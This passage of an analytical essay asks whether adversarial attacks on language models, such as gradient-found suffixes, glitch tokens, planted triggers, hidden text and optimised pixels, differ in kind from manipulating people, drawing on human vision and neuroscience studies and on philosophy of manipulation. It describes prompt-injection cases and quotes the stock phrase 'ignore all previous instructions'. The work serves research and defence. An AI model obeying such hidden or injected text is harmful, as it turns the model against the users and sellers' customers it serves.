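To test whether the changes had simply hidden useful detail, Elsayed and colleagues ran trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might alter a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and then ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the target answer more than half the time with all three pairs of answers, which lost detail alone can't explain. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in slow ones.

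People who could look as long as they liked generally still recognised the original object. One possible reason is that the brain has many connections from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, and a very short glimpse leaves little time to use them. The networks in the study had no such connections.

### The same question without a clock

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. In three experiments, each with about 390 people, they showed two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side until the person chose one. They capped the change to any pixel at 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels.

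In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) describe, for example, altering one copy of a picture of a vase of flowers so that a network labelled it a cat, and another so that the network labelled it a truck. They then asked people which copy looked more like a cat. Neither looks anything like a cat, and people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

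With the smallest changes, people chose the picture that matched the question 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A network that had not been used to make the changes did so 85.3 per cent of the time. The human bias grew with the size of the changes and averaged 3 to 7 percentage points above chance across all four sizes, depending on the experiment.

Each of the three designs had a weakness. People choosing the more cat-like of two cat pictures might have been picking the sharper one. When one picture had its changes flipped left to right, they might have been picking the more distorted one. The vase design avoids both problems, because people chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed from "cat" to "truck". But the question makes little sense, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

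The effect is real, but it is only a slight bias in a forced choice between two pictures of a vase, and nobody mistook the vase for a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues note that a weak effect on individuals could still be reliable across a large population, and raise the possibility of altering a politician's photograph to make the person look more trustworthy. They didn't test this. Their observers also had no other basis for choosing, whereas voters usually have other reasons that could outweigh a two-point bias.

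The researchers suggest that people are much less sensitive than networks because they learn to see in a richer environment than a collection of photographs, use vision for many tasks besides labelling, and perceive depth and separate objects. But people and networks seem to share some sensitivity to faint statistical patterns in natural images, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that adversarial changes carry usable features.

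### Can people read a network's nonsense?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can make sense of images that look meaningless but that a network confidently labels as objects. They told people that a machine had labelled the images and asked them to guess its labels. One image was a golden blob that the network called a bagel. In the first experiment, 200 people chose between the network's label and a random alternative for each of 48 images, and picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time.

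Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed their data to find how often people agreed with the network.

| Task | People who did better than chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | Agreement by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98 | 74 | 50 |
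| Network's first choice or its second | 91 | 62 | 50 |
| One of 48 labels | 88 | 10 | 2 |
| One of eight images like television static | 81 | 29 | 12.5 |
| What a network read an altered digit as | 89 | 16 | 11 |

The third row shows why the two measures give such different impressions. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing blindly would match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. The chance of *k* matches by guessing is:

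P(*k*) = C(48, *k*) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 48. This gives 37 per cent for one match and 26 per cent for two or more. About 45 per cent of blindfolded people would therefore have counted as agreeing. The real figure of 88 per cent is well above that, but across this task and a variant of it, not one of 335 people agreed with the network on even half of the images.

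Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were relying on obvious colours and shapes when they agreed with a network's labels. The network had labelled a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, which is a sensible guess if the other options are random. The researchers instead offered "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which suit an orange curve equally well. Over ten images with competing labels like these, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8 to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. The network had picked its labels from 1,000 options with more than 99 per cent confidence.

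They also made new images that looked like television static, and people agreed with the networks about these no more often than they would by chance. People could therefore partly interpret some of the networks' nonsense images but none of the others. The gibberish prompts that Melamed and colleagues found are similar in this respect.

### Changes that do alter what people report

Changes made using a more robust network affect people far more strongly. Developers can make a network more robust by searching for small changes that fool it during training and teaching it to label the altered pictures correctly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs, then showed them to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each. People chose from nine categories, including dog, frog, crab and insect.

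The researchers limited the total size of the change, which they measured by squaring the change in every colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root:

‖*δ*‖ = √(Σ *δ*ᵢ²)

Each picture had 150,528 colour values, ranging from 0 to 1. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart on this measure, and the researchers allowed changes of up to 30. Random changes of that size hardly affect what people see.

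When the researchers used a robust network to alter images, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When they aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit, didn't work either. People needed changes about twice as large as a similar robust network did to be disrupted as much.

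The changes to these pictures were larger than those in Veerabadran and colleagues' study, which may be why they affected people more. A total of 30 spread over the whole picture is about 20 levels per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale, more than Veerabadran and colleagues allowed for any pixel. The changes also seem to add features that people can recognise. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for two categories at once, the network combined features of both animals in ways that people could identify.

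A person who reports a dog after a program has faintly drawn one into a photograph is responding to something visible, even if they don't know the photograph is fake. The pictures are therefore a poor match for an adversarial suffix. The outcome is also limited to a label. The researchers could choose which of nine buttons a person was likely to press, but they didn't try to change what the person would do about the animal.

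### Stimuli designed to drive neurons

Some researchers design images to change brain activity directly. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network that models the visual system to design such images for monkeys. The images drove chosen groups of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, above the activity levels that natural images produce.

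A second team, whose work appeared on the same day, ran its search on a living monkey's brain. Williams, in *Machine Learning Optimizes Images for Stimulating Monkey Neurons*, describes how software showed the monkey images, recorded how its neurons responded, and used the recordings to generate new images that excited the cells more. The search proceeded by trial and error, using electrode recordings where an attack on a model would use a loss.

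*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a conventional image attack because it started from ordinary photographs. On the first day of each experiment, the researchers recorded responses to natural images at about ten sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Overnight, they fitted a network to those recordings and used it to work out small changes to a new set of photographs. On the second day, they showed the monkey both the original and the changed photographs.

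To measure precision, they split the change in activity into two parts, much as Ball and colleagues split the effect of a suffix. They counted the part along the direction they wanted as the intended effect and the part at right angles to it as side effects.

At one site, ordinary photographs produced between 54 and 294 electrical spikes a second, and the altered versions averaged 514. At another site, the average rose only to 152, within the range of 27 to 164 that ordinary photographs produced. Across four experiments with more complicated targets, the intended effect was about two and a half times the size of the side effects. The researchers describe the changes in their examples as nearly imperceptible.

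The network generally predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed. It also predicted that no single fixed change would work on every photograph, so the researchers computed a new one for each. They tested this prediction only on the network, but if it is right, these neurons have no equivalent of a universal suffix.

The closest experiment with human language is *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recorded people's brain responses to 1,000 varied sentences and fitted a model based on a GPT language model to predict the strength of the response. They then used it to select new sentences that would strongly excite or quieten the brain's language areas, and these had the predicted effect in new participants. The response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was.

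All four studies controlled neural activity, not decisions. The monkeys only had to look at the pictures, and a strong response in a language area doesn't mean the reader believed the sentence or would act on it. Bashivan hoped that a good model of neurons involved in emotion could one day help treat mood disorders, according to *Study shows that artificial neural networks can be used* (Medical Xpress, 2019). That would be a much broader effect on a person.

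### Steering choices in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried to control what people chose. They trained a network on records of people playing a game until it could predict their choices. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, and finally let the adversary play against real people.

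In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary controlled when each would pay a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to each option over the whole game, but by timing them it got people to choose the target option about 70 per cent of the time. In another game, people had to press a button for some symbols and hold back for others, and an adversary made them commit more errors. In a third, an adversary influenced how much money people entrusted to a partner.

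Of the human experiments here, this one comes closest to making people take an action the adversary chose. The adversary steered a series of decisions towards a goal the researchers had set. But participants saw every reward and had an obvious reason to respond to it. Only the plan behind the timing was hidden, as it might be with a con artist or a slot machine. The attack also took many rounds to shape a choice between a few simple options, while a suffix can change a long written answer in a single attempt.

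### Flashing lights, giant eggs and hidden words

Photosensitive seizures are the clearest everyday example of a meaningless signal having a powerful effect on people. In December 1997, a flashing scene in an episode of the *Pokémon* cartoon sent hundreds of children in Japan to hospital. But only some people are susceptible, and an attacker can't choose what the victim will do, whereas an attack on a model can make it write a sentence the attacker chose.

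Supernormal stimuli are exaggerated versions of natural signals. The biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that herring gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head, and some birds will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. An experimenter can strengthen these responses or direct them at the wrong object, but pecking and brooding are already part of the animal's behaviour. People may respond similarly to very sweet food or exaggerated faces. These signals are plainly visible, and they work because they resemble something that matters to the animal.

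Subliminal priming sounds much more like hidden text. In 1957, the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have increased sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing messages too briefly for a cinema audience to notice. He later admitted he had made up the results. Laboratory studies do support a smaller, short-lived effect, in which people make a simple response to a word faster after being shown a related word they don't consciously see.

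Claims about complex behaviour have held up much less well. In a 1996 experiment, students walked more slowly after working with words associated with old age. The students could see the words but didn't know their purpose. When another group repeated the experiment in 2012 with automatic timing, the effect disappeared. It returned only when the people running the sessions expected the students to slow down.

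Veerabadran and colleagues say their altered pictures differ from the stimuli in most priming research because the signal can pass for noise and a network can automatically tailor it to produce a chosen result. In their own experiments, however, the result was about as crude as a faster button press.

### Nobody has gradients for a person

The failure to find a suffix that works on people may be due more to limited access than to human resistance. GCG used gradients and ran 256,000 trials for one suffix, with the model in the same starting state each time. A session in the 2023 experiment with nine categories had 100 main trials. At that rate, one person would need 2,560 sessions to complete as many trials, and would get tired, learn from earlier trials and perhaps guess the purpose.

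Experiments on people have so far relied mostly on transfer, in which researchers use neural networks to design changes and then test those changes on people. In an earlier version of their paper, Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why the altered pictures failed once people had enough time. People might be fundamentally more robust, or they might be highly vulnerable to other changes that researchers can't find using these networks, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

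There is also a theoretical reason to expect people to have adversarial examples. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, must have them if its input has very many dimensions and it sometimes misclassifies ordinary noisy images. The argument doesn't imply that people and networks have the same adversarial examples, or that anyone could find the human ones in practice.

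The results so far suggest that attacks have larger effects when attackers have access to a more accurate model of the target. Image changes made with ordinary networks shifted people's answers by a few points, while changes made with robust networks, whose errors are more like people's, shifted most answers. In monkeys, changes made with a network fitted to one animal's neurons could target individual recording sites. Gaziv and colleagues call their human results lower bounds because a more accurate model of human vision might find changes that theirs missed. Researchers can also build such models without electrodes, as Dezfouli's team did from records of play. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports matching networks to differences between people's judgements using limited behavioural data.

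The main counterargument is that attacks tend to look more reasonable as they transfer more widely. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of a picture of a cat that researchers altered so that networks would classify it as a computer from many viewing angles. The altered picture had features that look like parts of a computer. In their own informal comparison, a cat altered towards "dog" looked more like a dog to people when the attack used ten networks than when it used fewer. Systems with very different designs have few quirks in common, so an attack that works on all of them probably has to use real features of dogs or computers. If people are one more such system, they should be able to partly recognise an attack that works on them.

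Results from text attacks partly support this. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, gibberish attacks built on small models didn't transfer to GPT-5, while the readable messages in *It's a TRAP!* often fooled several models. But Dujmović and colleagues found an exception in images. They selected images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When the alternative labels were well chosen, people agreed with the networks less often than chance.

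The counterargument also applies only to attacks made on one system and then tried on another. A search on a single person's brain wouldn't have to rely on features that other systems share. The monkey experiments are the closest anyone has come to such a search, and they controlled the firing of about ten sites at a time.

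## Is the difference from manipulating people one of kind or of degree?

A short argument makes the case for a difference in kind:

1. Manipulating a person works through that person's beliefs, desires, emotions or habits.
2. Some inputs steer a language model without working through anything of the sort.
3. Those inputs therefore belong to a different kind of influence from the manipulation of people.

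A con artist needs the victim to believe, want or fear something. The string that moved the ColdBrew Master to the top of a shopping list doesn't seem to give the model anything to believe about coffee machines. That suggests a difference in kind, but philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to work through beliefs and feelings, and researchers disagree about how much meaning the strange inputs carry. Any difference in kind would also be limited to certain inputs. Models, like people, respond to false authority and invented deadlines, so at most attackers have an extra kind of tool to use against models.

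### What counts as manipulating a person?

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat it as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, would bypass reason and be a clear case of manipulation, and a suffix looks a lot like it. If manipulation means bypassing reason, then a suffix qualifies. But then manipulating people would not always work through their beliefs and feelings. This definition also leaves out a lot of manipulation, such as guilt trips, since people who give in to them have usually thought about what they are doing.

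On the trickery view, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as a groundless suspicion or too much guilt. The philosopher Robert Noggle defended a version of this view in 1996. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it the most influential account but rejects it. The hidden text that described a fake DeBank site as official is trickery in this sense because it supplies false information, whereas a suffix supplies no information that anyone has identified.

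Pressure, such as nagging, sulking or threatening to end a friendship, makes refusing unpleasant but not impossible. An adversarial suffix doesn't make refusing any worse for a model.

The argument for a difference in kind therefore has trouble using any of these accounts. If manipulation can bypass reason, the claim that manipulating people always works through their reason is false. If manipulation requires trickery or pressure, a suffix isn't manipulation, and the comparison is between two different acts. Drugging a person also differs in kind from lying to them, so a difference between two acts doesn't establish a difference between people and machines.

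Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons rather than bypassing it, so that the victim's own thinking serves the manipulator's plan. Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator's attitude. In his view, manipulators don't care whether their methods show the target any good reason to act. That description would fit many advertisers, and it also fits someone who searches for an adversarial suffix, because the search program keeps whatever works.

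Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulation can be strictly defined. He describes it as influence that we see as operating a person like a mechanism, with cases ranging from clearly manipulative to innocent. This scale suggests that attacking a language model differs from manipulating a person in degree, but the comparison to a mechanism, which makes manipulation of people disturbing, is literally true of a model.

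*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines persuasion and manipulation as causing significant shifts in "human or model opinions" through dialogue. This definition covers a false claim of authority made to either a person or a model. It fits an adversarial suffix poorly, because a suffix can change a model's answer without any sign that it has changed an opinion.

### Hidden from whom?

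Many writers on technology define manipulation as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user can't see.

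Critics of this definition point to nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to miss. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) offer a possible reply. They argue that people who notice an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This seems too neat, because a parent who buys a teenager a phone after weeks of nagging has noticed the influence and hasn't really accepted it, but "coerced" is too strong a word.

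"Hidden" can mean invisible to people or, as in these definitions, unnoticed by the target of the influence. Mark Riedl's white note was invisible to visitors, but Bing received every word of it. Howard's two AI assistants both remarked that the extra algebra problem wasn't on the visible page, so the text was less hidden from them than from a teacher looking at the quiz.

Carroll and colleagues identify four features that definitions of manipulation tend to use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They were writing about AI systems that manipulate people, so applying these features to an attack on a model means reversing the roles. The table applies them to a seller who uses the coffee-machine string.

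| Mark | Meaning, with the roles reversed | Does the string have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The attacker gains from the influence | Yes, the seller gets more sales |
| Intent | The attacker plans for the effect | Yes, the seller searches for it |
| Covertness | The target doesn't know how the attacker is trying to change it | Yes for the shopper, unclear for the model |
| Harm | The target ends up worse off than it would have been | Possibly for the shopper, with no obvious harm to the model |

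All four marks fit best if the shopper is the one the seller manipulates and the model is the seller's tool. The usual moral objections to manipulation, that it harms people, undermines their autonomy or treats them as things, also apply to the shopper. If they don't apply to a model, the moral difference between deceiving a person and deceiving a model is the same whether the model is deceived by a readable lie or by machine-only gibberish.

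Carroll and colleagues also set aside what computer scientists call strategic manipulation, in which people adapt to an automated system to get the result they want, as applicants do when they hide lists of skills in their résumés. People also game rules that other people administer. In an example by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him because the officer asked her to. The man deceived the officer, but with the psychiatrist he only exploited the rules she had to follow. An attack on screening software can resemble the deception or the exploitation of rules, so gaming a system can't be what separates machines from people.

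### Does gibberish work without meaning?

If models have no beliefs, desires, emotions or habits, then the claim that an input works through nothing like a belief or desire is true of every input, including a polite request. All influence on models would then differ in kind from manipulating people, and gibberish would be no better an example than flattery. To distinguish machine-only attacks from other inputs, the claim has to mean that their effects don't depend on what the text means.

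Glitch tokens give the clearest support. Most of the ones Tang and colleagues tested stopped causing errors when the tokens changed but the visible words stayed the same, so the meaning of the words can't have caused the errors. The evidence for suffixes is less direct, but Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiments suggest that a suffix works more by crowding out the request than by persuading the model.

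David Lobina, who writes about language and the mind, takes the success of suffixes as evidence that models don't process language as people do. The argument above instead starts from how people process language and concludes that suffixes are a different sort of influence. Kervadec and colleagues' finding that gibberish and human prompts activate largely different units gives Lobina some support. But it also points to a weakness in his inference, because a model might process ordinary sentences in a fairly human way and strange strings in another. Optical illusions show that human vision has odd shortcuts, and nobody concludes from them that people can't really see. Using either argument to support the other would also be circular.

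One objection is that the gibberish contains meaning that models can read. Duan and colleagues garbled a sentence saying that the stock price of a company called GoldMine had increased by 20 per cent in the last week. The result is full of code and German fragments, but it still contains the company's name, the words "stock", "price" and "week", and the figure, though not the word "increased". A patient reader could work out that the price had moved by 20 per cent but would have to guess the direction. A model either infers the direction from the other fragments or guesses too.

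Models seem to learn to read garbled text before developers train them to follow instructions. Duan and colleagues gave simple maths problems, along with eight worked examples in plain language, to two models that had completed only their first round of training. Llama-3-8B solved 87 per cent of the readable problems and 42 per cent of the garbled ones, and Mistral-7B solved 71 and 38 per cent. Models may therefore learn to cope with damaged text as they learn language from the web, where a lot of text is damaged.

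For strings like these, the objection is right, and the difference between people and models is one of degree. The objection is much weaker for suffixes, because the search for them doesn't select for preserving a message. Some effects may need no content at all. Duan and colleagues cite work by Pfau and others in which meaningless filler tokens helped models solve certain problems, perhaps by giving them more positions at which to calculate.

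### Closer to drugging than to lying?

If a suffix isn't manipulation, it may be a form of tampering. Someone who drugs a guard gets through the door without changing the guard's opinion about who should be let in. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason if it works as well as a good one. A drug works without giving the guard any reason at all, and as far as anyone can tell, a suffix works on a model in the same way.

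Suffixes differ from drugs in other ways too. A drug changes the body for a time, while a suffix leaves the model's weights alone and has no effect once someone deletes it from the conversation. A suffix also reaches the model by the same route as every other message. Drugs are less precise as well. A sedative might make the guard sleepy or agreeable, but it can't make him recite a chosen sentence from an encyclopedia, as gibberish prompts have made models do.

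A planted trigger is closer to tampering, because the attacker changes the model's weights through the training data. Philosophers who write about free will discuss a more extreme version, which the encyclopedia calls global manipulation, where someone reprograms most of a person's mind by supernatural means, brain engineering or indoctrination. A planted trigger is far narrower, since the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Conditioning a person to react to a signal is a better comparison. But conditioning builds a habit, and the argument for a difference in kind counts habits among the ordinary routes for manipulating people. If a trained response to a word is a habit in a person, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be one in a model.

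An adversarial suffix arrives as a message, means little or nothing, leaves no lasting change in the model and can still produce an outcome that the attacker chose in detail. No familiar way of influencing people has all of these features. This is the strongest argument for a difference in kind, but it applies to only a small part of what attackers do to models.

### Ordinary deceit in an unseen channel

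Hidden text lacks one of those features, because it works through its meaning. It is ordinary deceit, or an ordinary command, placed where people don't look. Two people can do something similar by talking in front of a third in a language the third doesn't speak. Hidden text therefore doesn't support the argument for a difference in kind.

A defender of the argument could reply that the real difference is how readily models take orders from strangers. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore all previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse, because people judge a request by what they see and hear, who is asking and what is normal for the job, and they tend to pause and reconsider when something feels wrong.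 The essay argues that models reduce all of this to similarities between pieces of text.

But the same essay describes a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. He needed a long conversation and a convincing role, while an attacker might need only one sentence against a poorly defended model. The difference is in how much work the deception takes, and it has changed over time and varies between models. For example, all four of the hidden or visible instructions that reached Saxton's agents failed.

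In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that people resist manipulation better than models because they can stop and reason about which norm matters more in the situation. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and he says most successful attacks set these norms against one another, for instance by presenting a harmful answer as the helpful one. Con artists use similar tactics on people. In his view, current training gives models only shallow habits of responding safely to certain prompts, and models that reason before answering haven't solved the problem.

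If Millière is right, the most important difference between people and models shows up in readable attacks and has little to do with gibberish. A suffix that crowds out the request may leave no conflict for the model to reason about. Later results only partly agree with his claim about reasoning models. Persuasion still worked on the newer reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested, but less well than on an older model, though the requests differed.

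### If people could be searched

Another objection is that people might be just as vulnerable if someone could search for the right input. The fact that no one has found a suffix that works on people would then be due to a lack of the access needed to search for one, and would be weak evidence about the human mind.

Experiments can't yet settle the matter, but people do face a slower kind of search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different content, layouts and notifications on a platform's users and keeps whatever makes them buy more or stay longer. Carroll and colleagues suggest that recommendation systems may have learned in this way to favour angry posts and clickbait, which work through emotion and curiosity, as ordinary manipulation does. This is only weak evidence that meaningless inputs have less power over people, because platforms mostly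 choose among things that people made for other people to read, and so rarely test gibberish.

The objection also shows that access to a target's internals doesn't fully separate attacks on machines from manipulation of people. An outsider attacking a closed model such as GPT-5 has no gradients either, and has to rely on trial and error or on strings made for other models. The outsider still has advantages that a con artist lacks, since a model can start each conversation with no memory of the last attempt. But someone with the weights of an open model can compute gradients, which neither of the others can do. If the attacker's method is what makes the difference, then the difference is partly between open and closed models.

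### If training could fix it

Better training might remove the weakness. According to Schneier on Security, nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them. The success rate of suffixes already varies widely from one model to another.

This objection doesn't refute the argument by itself, because a temporary weakness can still be different in kind while it lasts. The experiments on images make the objection stronger. Changes that fooled networks trained to resist such attacks also altered what most people reported seeing, so the training had made attacks harder and also made the remaining ones less specific to machines. If language models respond to training in the same way, successful attacks on them should start to look more like ordinary persuasion. Nobody has shown that yet for text, and Millière warns that reasoning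 abilities may bring new weaknesses.

### The five families compared

The table applies the four questions to each family. Altered images have two rows because those that contain words work differently from those that don't. For an ordinary lie, the first three answers would be yes, and an attacker could improve the lie by trial and error on people or models.

| Family | Can a person perceive the signal? | Does it make sense to a person? | Does it work through its meaning? | Could the same search find it against a person? |
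|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | Yes | Only in fragments | Mostly not, on current evidence | Not with any existing access to a brain |
| Glitch token | Yes | Sometimes, as a name or word | No | No, it comes from a gap in one model's training |
| Planted trigger | Usually | Often | Not through its ordinary meaning alone | It needs training, and conditioning is a rough human parallel |
| Hidden text | Not until someone reveals it | Yes | Yes | Yes, by trial and error |
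| Image with hidden words | Not easily at full size | Yes, once legible | Yes | Yes, for the wording |
| Image with optimised pixels | Barely | Seldom | Disputed, since some changes may use real features | In part, by making changes on a network and testing them on people |

Hidden text differs from a lie only in that people can't perceive it. Glitch tokens don't work through meaning, but an attacker can't choose what they do. Only adversarial suffixes and optimised pixels give an attacker close control over the result while carrying little apparent meaning.

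These two families of attack do differ in kind, but people are also open to influences that carry no message, from flashing lights to faintly altered photographs. Models differ from people in how precisely such influences can control them, which is a matter of degree. Someone could reasonably say that the gap between a two-point bias in people and a whole chosen sentence from a model is large enough to count as a difference in kind. That judgement would depend on experiments that have barely begun to search for human weaknesses.

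### What a reviewer can notice, and what advice helps

For anyone protecting a system, it matters more whether a person could catch the attack. A reviewer who reads the text will spot a typical suffix at once, though few people read everything that an automated system receives. A glitch token may pass for a username, and a planted trigger may be a normal word. A reviewer can find hidden text by reading the extracted text, but the displayed page gives no sign of it unless it leaves suspicious gaps like those in Matthew Elliott's court filings. With optimised pixels, even a reviewer who sees exactly what the model receives may find nothing wrong.

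Advice based on human psychology is useful against some of these attacks. Companies teach staff to be wary of urgency, check who is asking and refer odd requests to a manager. Schneier on Security similarly recommends that developers train a drive-through system narrowly on food orders and have it pass anything else to a person. This approach makes sense for false authority and hidden commands, which a model can recognise from their content. It helps much less against a suffix or altered pixels, because the attack may also affect the model's judgement about whether to ask for help.

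Remedies designed for people can also work differently on models, even when the attack is readable. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* studies whether telling people that an AI adviser is manipulating them reduces its effect on their beliefs. In the closest of the experiments on models, Graves told them that a text contained an instruction in invisible characters, and they became far more likely to follow it. His note was a hint rather than a warning, so a clear warning might have worked better. But a developer would have to test it on each model, since even the door-in-the-face technique made some models more compliant and others less.
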